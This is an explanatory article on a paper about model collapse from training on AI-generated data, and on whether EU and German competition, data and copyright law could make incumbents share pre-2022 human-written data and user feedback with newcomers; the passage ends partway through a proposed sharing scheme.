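# Rupprecht Podszun and co-authors on model collapse and access to human-generated data

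## What does the paper argue?

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in AI models when each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones. In 2024 eight researchers, half of them lawyers, argued that this engineering problem is also a competition problem. They argued that AI-generated text is making the web less useful as training material, and that firms that collected their data before this began may become impossible to compete with. The title of their working paper begins *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data*. A shorter version, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues' *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, appeared in the Digest, the online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (JOLT). It is undated but mentions the disunity at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so it came out after that. The argument below comes from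 the Digest version, which the authors describe as an abbreviated account of the longer paper's findings.

Four of the eight authors work on the technology or its governance. John Burden and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Burden studies how to evaluate AI systems and make them safe, and Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on the risks and governance of the most advanced AI. Maurice Chiodo, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, works on the ethics of technologies built on mathematics. Dennis Müller is at the University of Cologne's institute of mathematics education. The other four are lawyers. Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan is at Cambridge, and Lisa Markschies and Herbert Zech are at Humboldt University in Berlin, where Zech teaches technology and IT law. Rupprecht Podszun holds a chair in civil and competition law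 at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf.

Podszun works in competition law, which deals with conduct, contracts and takeovers that keep rivals out of a market. An engineer only needs to know whether synthetic data makes a model worse, but a competition law argument also has to establish who holds the better data, whether a rival could find an equivalent elsewhere, and what customers lose if it can't. The paper's proposals rest on the ordinary competition law theory that firms without challengers become less efficient and have less reason to innovate.

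### Model collapse and the red hats

A generative model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from training data: huge collections of text, images or other content, in which it picks up what tends to go with what. Developers have gathered much of this by scraping, which means running programs that copy web pages in bulk. Synthetic data is content that an AI model produced. When it slips unidentified into a dataset meant to be human-made, the authors call the dataset contaminated. (Engineers more often use that word for the leakage of test questions into training data, a separate problem.)

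The standard reference on model collapse is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of the term in the research, some of which conflict. Burden and colleagues use it for two rather different outcomes: a model that ends up producing gibberish and a model that gradually forgets whatever is rare. They compare the process to photocopying a photocopy, and their worked example covers only the forgetting.

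Suppose that 1% of people wear red hats and 99% wear blue ones, and that a model learns from a random sample of 20 people. Each person in the sample wears blue with probability 0.99, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A model trained on such a sample may never produce a red hat. Its output then goes onto the web, where the next developer collects data, and the authors now put the share of red hats at 0.5%. They give no derivation, but the number follows if half of the new pool is the old human-made material and half comes from a model that never mentions red hats:

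½ × 1% + ½ × 0% = 0.5%

The chance that a fresh sample of 20 contains no red hats is now 0.995^20, or about 90%. If the model's output makes up three quarters of the pool, the share of red hats is 0.25% and the chance of missing them is about 95%. The authors conclude that red hats vanish after enough rounds. They expect the decline to be continuous, and perhaps too slow for anyone to notice from one model to the next.

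Random sampling has no bias against red hats. At least one turns up in 18% of samples, where red hats make up 5% or more, far above their true share, and the average across all possible samples is exactly 1%. The process runs one way because a model that has seen too many red hats can still lose them in a later round, but a model that has seen none can't bring them back. (Biologists call the same effect in small populations genetic drift.) The authors also give a second cause: training tends to under-sample rare features and over-sample common ones. That would reduce the share of red hats every time, even without an unlucky draw.

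The result also depends on the small sample. With 1,000 people instead of 20, the chance of missing every red hat drops to about 1 in 23,000. Real training sets are much larger than that, so the material at risk is much rarer than one item in a hundred. And red hats disappear entirely only if human-made text keeps shrinking as a share of the pool. If people go on mentioning red hats at the old rate and always supply half of the text, the share in the pool can't fall below 0.5%, however bad the models are. So the example illustrates the mechanism fairly, but it doesn't show how fast or how far real models would deteriorate.

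### From spoiled data to a closed market

The step from hats to markets is the authors' own contribution. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI output spreads online. Developers keep scraping the web, so each new collection takes in more text and images that earlier models produced.
2. Nobody can reliably take it out again. Methods for detecting AI-generated content work poorly, and date stamps don't settle the matter, because anyone can change them.
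3. Later datasets are therefore worse. The later a developer collected its data, the more synthetic data is in it and the greater the danger of collapse.
4. Firms with pre-2022 data, meaning human-generated data collected before generative AI came into wide use, keep an advantage that money may not buy. A newcomer with enough capital can pay for chips, electricity and staff. It can't go back and collect the data of 2021, and those who did may refuse to sell or share.
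5. This blocks entry. Power stays with a few incumbents, who can extend it into other markets that come to rely on AI tools, such as healthcare services and manufacturing.
6. The law should open access to such data, and soon, because contamination gets harder to repair the longer it goes on.

The first step is the least controversial. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), an article on a website that documents AI's harms, cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out show signs of AI writing. Such a page may still be largely a person's work, so the figure is better evidence that AI writing has spread than of how much purely synthetic text a scraper would collect.

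Steps 3 and 4 need more care, because contamination also hurts incumbents. An established firm that wants to train on this year's web scrapes the same pages as everyone else. Its advantage is limited to older data that others lack, and much of the older public web isn't exclusive to it, since the Internet Archive and others kept copies. Podszun and his co-authors therefore emphasize private material. Platforms that ran e-mail, messaging, spelling and grammar checkers, or photo and video storage before 2022 took in enormous amounts of human writing and imagery that never appeared on a public page, so no scraper copied it and newcomers can't get it from an archive.

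Radsch (2026) raises a similar concern in *Layered Data Layered Power*, which sorts AI firms' data into four kinds: their own proprietary data, including what users generate; proprietary data licensed from others; public data from outside, typically scraped or obtained through a technical interface; and synthetic data. On her account, the kinds reinforce one another, which adds to the incumbents' lead. A firm with all four can use the others to make up for a weakness in one, such as an increasingly contaminated web, but a newcomer that relies mainly on scraping can't.

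Holding people's mail does not mean a firm is free to train on it, however. Burden and colleagues note that holders may cite privacy, copyright or trade secrets when they refuse others access. Privacy, at least, can also restrict what the holder itself does. They argue that only these firms could train a model on private mail or messages, but give no example of one that has.

The authors qualify every step of their argument. They write that work on preventing model collapse "might prove insufficient in the long term" and that it is uncertain how badly contamination will affect future systems. Chiodo also said it was unclear how much of a problem model collapse would be, in remarks quoted by Landymore in *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*, an article for the news site Futurism. He added that if it did become a problem, cleaning the data would be "prohibitively expensive, probably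 impossible".

So step 6 rests on precaution. Clean data is cheap to keep now and may be impossible to recreate later, so it is reasonable to act before the harm is certain. This is a good argument for preserving old data, but less obviously one for making its owners share it, since a firm that thinks its old data is valuable already has good reason to keep it safe. The case for compulsory sharing also requires steps 4 and 5, the claims about the market, to be true.

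Podszun and co-authors also make an argument about fairness. They point out that established providers contaminate the web in direct proportion to their commercial success, so the firms that do the most to degrade the public supply of human-generated data are also among those with the best private stocks of it.

### Feedback from users

The second input the authors worry about is human feedback, meaning people's ratings and corrections of a model's answers. Training on a large dataset produces a base model, which has most of the abilities of the finished product but may ignore the question or answer it offensively. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a sample of the model's outputs, and the developer uses their judgements to adjust the model. The authors call the result a "layer of manners" on top of what the model has learned from the dataset.

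Most of this work, they say, is done by paid workers. But a provider with a large user base, such as OpenAI, can also get it from customers, by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each answer or by showing two answers and asking which is better. Millions of people doing this regularly can supply far more feedback than a paid workforce could. The provider can also train its next model on what it collects from users, which gives it fresh human-generated data as the web becomes a worse source of it.

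Podszun and his co-authors conclude from this that newcomers are locked out. A good product attracts users, and their ratings improve it, which attracts more users. A newcomer can't attract many users without a competitive product, but it needs many users to make its product competitive.

This argument doesn't depend on model collapse, because it would hold even if the web contained no synthetic data. However contaminated the web is, the argument fails if paid raters are as good as users. Since paid labour already does most of the work, as the authors say, the lock-out requires user ratings to be more useful to a developer than the ratings it can buy, and having more user ratings doesn't establish that.

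One early finding favours real users over paid workers as a source of human data. Researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They found signs of ChatGPT in around a third of the summaries, according to Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models*. If paid workers use chatbots, a newcomer who pays for human judgement may get synthetic data anyway. But the study covered only 46 responses, and chatbots summarise especially well, so the share could be much lower for other kinds of paid work.

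### The comparison with pre-war steel

The paper compares data from before 2022 to low-background steel to explain why the date matters so much. Steelmakers blow air, or oxygen taken from air, through molten iron. After the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the air carried radioactive particles, and traces of them ended up in new steel. This made new steel a poor material for Geiger counters and other sensitive instruments, so their makers sought older metal, much of it from ships. One source was the German fleet that its own crews sank at Scapa Flow in Scotland in 1919.

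The comparison to low-background steel predates the paper. People on the web took it up within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and Rickard (2023) set it out in a short post in June 2023, *The Low-Background Steel of AI*. He was less sure than Burden and seven colleagues that human-only data would be more valuable. He wrote that AI output might degrade later models trained on it, but might also be better data than people produce, and that human-only collections could lose value because they are full of mistakes and bias. He asked whether spell-checkers and grammar assistants had made models any worse. Burden and colleagues list the providers of these tools among the holders of clean data, although text corrected with them is already partly machine-written.

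The history of the steel also fits the comparison poorly. At its peak, fallout from weapons tests added 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background of about 2.40. The level began to fall after governments agreed on a partial test ban in 1963, and by 2008 the addition was down to 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for all but the most sensitive equipment. By contrast, AI-generated text on the web doesn't decay, and its producers make more of it each year. This could make the data problem worse than the steel problem ever was, though newly scraped data could still become good enough, as new steel did, if developers learn to filter it or to train safely on a mixture of human and AI-generated text.

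Unlike old steel, old data also goes stale. Ilia Shumailov, lead author of the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he didn't see historical data as a solution, partly because there may be too little of it for ever larger models and partly because the world changes. He said nobody could predict today's news from the past hundred years of news, since the technology, the vocabulary and people's understanding of the issues have all changed. A newcomer with perfect access to data from 2021 would still need another source to learn about 2026.

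Chiodo, as Landymore quotes him, treats all data from before 2022 as clean and everything after it as dirty. In the Digest, the authors are more cautious, writing that contamination grows with time and that data from 2024 might still be clean enough to train on. If so, the incumbents' head start is smaller than the steel comparison suggests, because a firm founded in 2023 could have collected usable data too. In one respect, though, the comparison understates the authors' case. The steel in a shipwreck runs out, while any number of developers can train on the same dataset, so a holder that shares its data loses exclusivity but keeps the data.

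The authors worry about everyone who reads things online, as well as AI developers. As synthetic content gets harder to tell from real content, checking a claim takes more time and money, and they expect the rich to manage this best because they have better tools and know more about where information comes from. They fear for democratic debate, and for friendships and other personal ties that depend on believing what one reads. They concede that fair access to uncontaminated data would not be enough to solve all this, though it "may well constitute a necessary policy". They don't explain how it would help, and a store of old text for training models does little for a voter who wants to know whether this morning's news story is true.

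## Do newcomers need pre-2022 data and user feedback to compete?

The idea that old data gives its holders a lasting lead goes back to the Nature paper on model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that their results suggest a "first mover advantage" in training large language models. They warned that later versions may become increasingly hard to train without web data from before the mass adoption of AI or direct access to large amounts of human writing. These are roughly the two inputs that Podszun and his co-authors say newcomers lack.

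### The experiment behind the premise

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up from one generation of models to the next. A finite sample can miss rare things, as with the red hats. A model may also be too simple for its material. For example, a single bell curve can't accurately describe data with two humps, however much data there is. Finally, the training procedure may fail to find the best model. The model loses rare material in early collapse, and by late collapse its output varies far less than the original data and hardly resembles it.

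Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, on a set of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

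They measured the damage by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained without any of the original text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

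The paper that supports the premise also contains the first hint of a remedy. Its severe result comes from models trained only on their predecessor's output, and no developer has a reason to train models that way.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping the original data prevents collapse. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to everything collected so far. Adding data also makes the dataset bigger, so they ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same pace but contained only the models' own output. Those models still deteriorated,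 though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original text made the difference.

They explain the result with linear regression, where a model estimates how an outcome depends on *d* inputs from *T* noisy data points. If the noise has variance σ², the first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

That model then labels *T* new points for its successor, with fresh noise. If the new points replace the old ones, each model inherits all its predecessor's mistakes and adds a full set of its own. After *n* generations:

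error when replacing = E₁ × n

If the new points join the old ones, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives. Its noise moves the estimate by 1/*i* as much, and because the error is a squared quantity, it adds only 1/*i*²:

error when adding = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × E₁

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second, even though real data makes up only a tenth of the pool by then.

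Accumulating data doesn't fully solve the problem. In a test with images of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost their glasses and other accessories, much as the red hats vanish. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved in *When Models Don't Collapse* that under standard assumptions collapse is avoidable even as the real share of the data approaches zero. They also proved that without some of those assumptions collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, even with the original data still in the training set.

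The remedy for model collapse requires the original data, which is important for the competition argument. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nobody needs to set human text aside for the future, because the leading labs have already collected it. That is reassuring for those labs, but Podszun and his co-authors complain about this very imbalance. If newcomers can't get enough clean data of their own, these results strengthen the case against the incumbents.

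### How much harm does a small share do?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give the main reply to the optimists. They ask what happens when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, however large the dataset gets. For linear regression with many more data points than inputs, they find

error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

where *N* is the number of data points, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Past a certain size, then, a bigger dataset hardly helps, and the authors call this collapse. They say it can happen with a synthetic share of only 1%.

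The damage is smaller than that figure suggests because the share of synthetic data is squared in the formula. At a 1% share, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of *c*². At 25% it is about 6% of *c*², and at 50% it is a quarter. A small share of synthetic data therefore does little damage unless the data is very bad. The researchers also trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on children's stories and found that synthetic text slowed the gains from extra data. They predict that the gains will eventually level off.

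## Could existing law make data holders share?

Even if newcomers need older human-written data, its holders can keep it to themselves unless a law obliges them to share. Burden and colleagues looked for such a law, mainly in the EU, and concluded that no existing rule fully fits the purpose. They focused mostly on competition law, starting with the tools that are easiest to use.

### Exclusive contracts and mergers

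Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. It could apply to a data holder whose contracts forbid its partners to license a database to anyone else, or to collect similar data themselves. It could also apply if a dominant AI firm insisted that a publisher license its archive to nobody else, or to others only on worse terms. But exclusivity isn't unlawful in itself, and a court that strikes out an exclusivity clause only allows the holder to deal with others, without requiring it to.

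When a merger threatens competition, the authorities can block it or attach conditions, which could include giving rivals access to a dataset. The European Commission did something similar in 2020, when Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. Google promised that for ten years other firms' health apps could go on using Fitbit data if the user agreed. But the authorities can only set such conditions when there is a merger, so they can't use them on a firm that built up its archive by running its own e-mail service for 20 years.

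### A newcomer asks for old e-mail

Most disputes over access to data therefore fall under Article 102 TFEU, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The claimant has to show that the holder is dominant in some market and that its refusal is abusive, and the holder must have no good justification for refusing. Suppose a start-up is building a chatbot and asks a large e-mail provider for the messages its e-mail users wrote before 2022. The provider, which has its own chatbot, refuses.

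The start-up would first have difficulty showing that the e-mail provider dominates the relevant market. A large share of e-mail accounts proves little, because the start-up wants text to train on. If the market is training text in general, the provider competes with book publishers, news archives, forums and free copies of the old web, and its share may be small. The start-up would prefer a narrower market, such as private correspondence from before 2022. Nobody sells that, but this needn't defeat the claim, because the EU's Court of Justice accepted in its *IMS Health* judgment of 2004 that the market for an input can be hypothetical. Even in the narrower market, the provider may not be dominant, because several large e-mail providers have such archives.

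Next, the start-up has to show that the refusal is abusive. The Court set the standard for this in 1998 in *Bronner*, which the law firm Noerr calls a landmark decision in *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a bigger rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery network, the only nationwide one. The Court held that a refusal is abusive only if

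- it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks;
- it has no objective justification; and
- the firm can't do business without access, because no actual or potential substitute exists.

The small publisher couldn't meet this standard because it could sell its paper by post and in shops, even if that was less convenient. It also wasn't enough that a small paper couldn't afford its own network. The publisher would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for one with a circulation as large as the rival's.

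On that last point the start-up has a better case than the newspaper had. A newspaper with enough money could hire its own delivery people, but a start-up can't build a second archive of e-mail from 2015 at any price. However, the start-up might be able to use other text instead. The experiments on model collapse suggest that models benefit from original human text, but not that it has to be e-mail. If the incumbents built their chatbots without private messages, a court is unlikely to find that a newcomer needs them.

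### Does the Android Auto judgment help?

In February 2025 the Court relaxed the *Bronner* standard for some digital platforms. Enel, an Italian energy group, had an app called JuicePass for finding and reserving charging points for electric cars. It wanted the app to work on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard, and Google refused. Enel would probably have lost under *Bronner*. The law firm Clifford Chance explains in *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) that the app remained successful without Android Auto, and that access would only have made it more attractive.

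The Court held that such a refusal can be abusive anyway. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), adds that the platform's owner may still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity. The decisive fact was that Google had opened Android Auto to other firms' apps. When a dominant firm creates a platform to share with others, Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) explains, a claimant no longer has to prove that access is indispensable. The firm may even have to develop the missing technical link, for appropriate payment. The claimant's task is still not trivial, because competition authorities must show that the refusal is capable of harming competition, as another law firm notes in Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?*

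An e-mail archive is more like the Austrian delivery network than like Android Auto. The provider stored the messages to run its mail service and never offered them to AI developers, so the strict *Bronner* conditions probably still apply.

The start-up could try a broader reading of the judgment. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the competition lawyer Pablo Ibáñez Colomo thinks that a dominant firm which deals with outsiders in one market can't justify refusing them in a related one by arguing that access isn't indispensable. Some e-mail providers let outside apps, such as calendars, read a user's messages with that user's consent, so the start-up could say that the service is already open. But opening one mailbox at its owner's request is very different from handing over everybody's. The argument is stronger if the provider has already licensed its archive to another AI developer.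 This gives data holders a reason not to share, since a holder that shares with nobody is the safest from claims.

### Privacy, copyright and the years in court

The provider may also have a good justification for refusing, particularly because the start-up wants e-mails. A message contains personal details of its sender, its recipient and anyone they discuss. The account holder's consent doesn't cover the other people, and deleting names may not hide their identities. Many messages also contain trade secrets of the provider's business customers.

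Copyright in a message normally belongs to whoever wrote it, so the provider can't license it to the start-up. But copyright doesn't always defeat a claim for access. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters relied on it to withhold their programme listings from a publisher who wanted to print a complete weekly television guide. The Court found an abuse because the listings were a by-product of broadcasting, nobody else had them, and the refusal kept a new product off the market. Old e-mail is a by-product too, but the provider, unlike the broadcasters, normally doesn't own the copyright, and another chatbot may not count as a new product.

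Burden and colleagues point out that even if the start-up won, it isn't clear what it would get. A court could order the provider to hand over a copy, to answer requests through a technical interface, or to allow only federated learning, in which the start-up's model trains on data that stays with the provider. Federated learning reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because models can memorise passages they train on. It could also require the start-up to run its unfinished model on a competitor's machines. Finally, the court would have to set a price, and an archive that has never been for sale has no market price to start from.

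This process takes years. Enel asked Google for access in 2018, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025, and the case then had to return to the Italian court. A start-up that waited that long for training data would probably run out of money.

### Germany's rule on data access

Germany tried to make such claims easier in 2021, when it added section 20(1a) to its competition act. Section 20 protects firms that depend on a more powerful one, even if the powerful firm doesn't dominate the market. The new paragraph makes clear that a firm can be dependent because it needs data that another firm controls. Refusing to grant access for reasonable payment can then be unlawful, even if nobody has traded such data before.

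This would spare the start-up the argument over dominance, and it wouldn't matter that nobody sells old e-mail. But the start-up would still have to prove that it depends on the messages, and the objections based on privacy and other people's rights would remain.

Burden and colleagues write that the provision hasn't yet proved effective in practice. They suspect this is because many AI companies need venture capital, and few investors want to fund a long lawsuit against a technology giant. A young company is more likely to join an incumbent's ecosystem than to challenge it. This is plausible, but the lack of complaints could also mean that start-ups don't think old data is worth a lawsuit.

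### Google's search data

Podszun and his co-authors are more hopeful about the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It applies to gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission has designated, and a rival that relies on it doesn't have to prove dominance or abuse. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. Other search engines can ask for this data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and the gatekeeper must first anonymise any personal data.

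Google has had to share search data since March 2024, and its first attempt shows how little such a duty can achieve. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dataset of about 30 billion rows per quarter, which was on average four and a half months old when it reached a buyer. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Google's approach removed 90 to 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's Q&A *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google also excluded AI chatbots from the scheme, and there was no meaningful uptake.

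In July 2026 the Commission therefore told Google in detail what to do. Chatbots that offer search now qualify, and Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The decision also settles the kind of practical questions that the e-mail case leaves open:

- **Price.** Google may charge for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this takes. It had wanted a price based on the data's value.
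- **Time.** Google must supply the data as quickly as it gets it internally, as far as that is feasible, but no sooner than seven days after the search. Each recipient can have access for up to five years.
- **Security.** Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets and pass an independent audit before they get it, another within six months and then one every year.

Burden and colleagues hoped that the DMA's access rules would solve some of these practical problems, and that part of their hope has come true. But Google disputes that the safeguards are good enough. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that the decision would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, and endanger trade secrets and national security.

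But the scheme does little about contaminated training data. Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services, and the Commission expressly forbids them to train general-purpose AI models on it. The data also consists of recent queries and clicks, whereas the authors want prose from before 2022. It is closer to human feedback, the other input they worry about. A click on the third result suggests that the first two weren't much use, and a search engine with more users collects more of this feedback. So the decision addresses the kind of lock-out the authors describe, but in search.

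Even there, a newcomer must be fairly well established to benefit. It needs to have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search in the EU for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. The smallest start-ups, which have the most trouble attracting users, don't qualify.

Extending the same approach to e-mail would require new law or at least a new designation, because Gmail isn't among the eight Google services that the Commission designated in 2023. Anonymisation would also be a technical problem. To protect people's identities, Google must delete search queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. It must also remove or generalise details until each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. That may leave plenty of useful queries,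 but it would destroy most of an e-mail archive, since nearly every message is longer than a query and many contain names. The remaining messages would be short and commonplace. Model collapse begins with the loss of rare material, so this kind of anonymisation would remove what makes old human text valuable.

Burden and colleagues also put some hope in American courts, which were then considering whether to break up some of the largest technology firms. A court could separate a firm's data from the rest of its business or give others access to it. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, declined to make it sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026. Mehta's order, like the Commission's decision, is about competition in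 search and doesn't give competitors access to old e-mail.

### The Data Act and the AI Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars, machines and household appliances the right to obtain the data from those products or have it passed to another firm. It binds the firms that hold the data, often the manufacturers. E-mail accounts aren't connected products, and logs of engine temperatures are no use for training a chatbot to write.

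The AI Act could help keep future data clean. It requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, starting in August 2026 under the Act as adopted. If the marks survive copying and editing, developers can filter out synthetic text when they scrape the web. This would help both newcomers and incumbents, but it would not help them filter out synthetic text that went online unmarked in earlier years.

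Article 10 of the same act sets standards for the data used to train high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Burden and colleagues consider Article 10 insufficient because it targets developers, who already have good reason to avoid bad data, and places no direct obligation on data suppliers. It could even make matters worse for newcomers, who have to meet a quality standard but gain no right to the data that would help them meet it.

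### Permission to copy

Recent developments in copyright law look more promising for newcomers. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, gave his opinion in the court's first case on generative AI. The Hungarian news-site operator Like Company had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a pool, with measurements, that the article did not mention.

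The Hungarian court also asked whether a developer may train a model on press articles without permission. Szpunar considered this question hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he still answered it. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks EU law generally allows such training under an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The judges haven't ruled yet and don't have to follow him. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

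Even if the judges agree, the exception won't get the start-up the e-mails in the provider's archive. It covers only "lawfully accessible works", so a developer may copy only what it can already lawfully access. The start-up has no lawful access to the archive, and the exception doesn't oblige the provider to grant it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that under the opinion a developer also may not get around technical barriers. A holder can therefore keep its data outside the exception by restricting access to it.

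The exception is more useful for old public web pages, which newcomers can find in archives. But rightholders can opt out of it, and many began to object to AI training only after ChatGPT appeared. So an incumbent that copied a site in 2021 may have material that a newcomer can't lawfully copy today, even if the archived version is free of AI-generated text.

Szpunar's opinion barely mentions competition law. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar cites neither Article 102 nor the DMA, although he relies on many claims about the market. One is that publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block the programs that collect text for chatbots. Schrepel replies that Google uses the same programs for its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them risks losing readers from search.

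A newcomer without a search engine has no such leverage over publishers, who lose little by blocking it. In that case, Google's position in search also gives it an advantage in obtaining text that people are writing now. About eleven months before the opinion, the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of press content. If the investigation leaves publishers free to refuse Google without disappearing from search, Google will lose some of that advantage, but newcomers still won't have a right to the text.

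## What sharing scheme do the authors propose, and how has it been received?

Because no existing law gives newcomers the access they would need, Burden and colleagues outline a new regime, preferably a global one. They list five measures:

1. Holders of large uncontaminated datasets would have to give access to anyone with a demonstrable need, especially newcomers. They could recover reasonable costs but not charge a monopoly price.
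2. AI providers with very popular platforms would have to let rivals offer their services there, so that the rivals could gather human feedback.
3. A data trustee would store whatever pre-2022 data still exists, collect as much other data as possible now, and keep adding new data that is verifiably human-made.
4. Everyone would have equal access to the stored data, through access points in different regions, with precautions against large-scale misuse.
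5. Governments would encourage a voluntary market in which smaller firms could also sell their data. They might subsidise public datasets too, preferably several that compete.

The authors base their proposal for opening up platforms on Amazon Marketplace, where other traders sell alongside Amazon, though they want a fairer version. A person using an incumbent's chatbot could send a question to a newcomer's model instead, and the newcomer would receive the person's rating of the answer. The authors expect the newcomer's model to be worse and suggest that higher query limits could attract users. But the newcomer would have to pay for the computing, and people who have used up their allowance elsewhere may not be typical users. The rules would also have to stop the incumbent from training on its rivals' answers and ratings.

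The trustee would have trouble deciding what to accept. The authors want it to keep collecting "verifiably uncontaminated" data, although they trust neither detection tools nor date stamps. The trustee could be confident about a printed book from 1990, but not about a forum post from last week. Even a recording of a public hearing may contain a speech that a chatbot wrote.

The authors hope that data from 2024 is still clean enough, and they think better tools might one day remove that year's relatively crude AI text. They don't expect such tools to work on data from later years, so they want the trustee to start quickly. A delay may matter less for public pages, because web archives already hold copies from 2024.

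The authors suggest mandatory sharing by gatekeepers as a way to encourage a voluntary market. This makes sense as a bargaining tactic, because if newcomers can get similar data from a public source, a private holder can't demand as much for its own and has more reason to agree to a licence.

### Mobile phones and seeds

The authors borrow FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms from patent law. A phone that connects to a 4G network uses many patented inventions, and the owners of the essential patents normally promise to license them to any manufacturer on FRAND terms. Otherwise an owner could demand an exorbitant price once the whole industry depended on the standard. The owner also benefits, because inclusion in the standard brings in fees from every phone maker. An e-mail provider has made no such bargain, so lawmakers would have to impose the duty to share on it.

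The second model is benefit sharing, which comes from environmental law. Under the Nagoya Protocol, part of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a country can require companies to get its consent before they use its genetic resources, such as a medicinal plant, and to agree on how to share the benefits. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture replaces these separate deals with a common pool of seeds and a standard contract. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025), a plant breeder can pay 0.77% of its sales of any new product that contains material from the pool, if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding. Or it can pay 0.5% of all its sales of the species concerned.

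Burden and colleagues' scheme looks most like the seed pool. A trusted body, such as an international organisation, would hold the data, and a global fund would collect a royalty each time someone used the data for training.

### One training run

Suppose the start-up that wanted old e-mails now applies under this scheme. It asks for an old discussion forum that the trustee stores and the private messages that the e-mail provider still holds.

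The start-up first has to demonstrate a need for the data, but the authors don't define what counts as a need. If it must prove that it can't compete without the data, it faces much the same difficulty as under *Bronner*. If it only has to show that it is training a model, incumbents qualify too, and they would probably want access to each other's archives. The trustee also has to check that the start-up won't use the data for large-scale harm.

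The form of access depends on how sensitive the data is. The start-up might get a copy of the forum but have to use federated learning for the e-mails. It would then send its unfinished model to the provider, which trains the model on the messages and returns the parameter changes. The start-up adds these to what the model has learned elsewhere, and they repeat the process.

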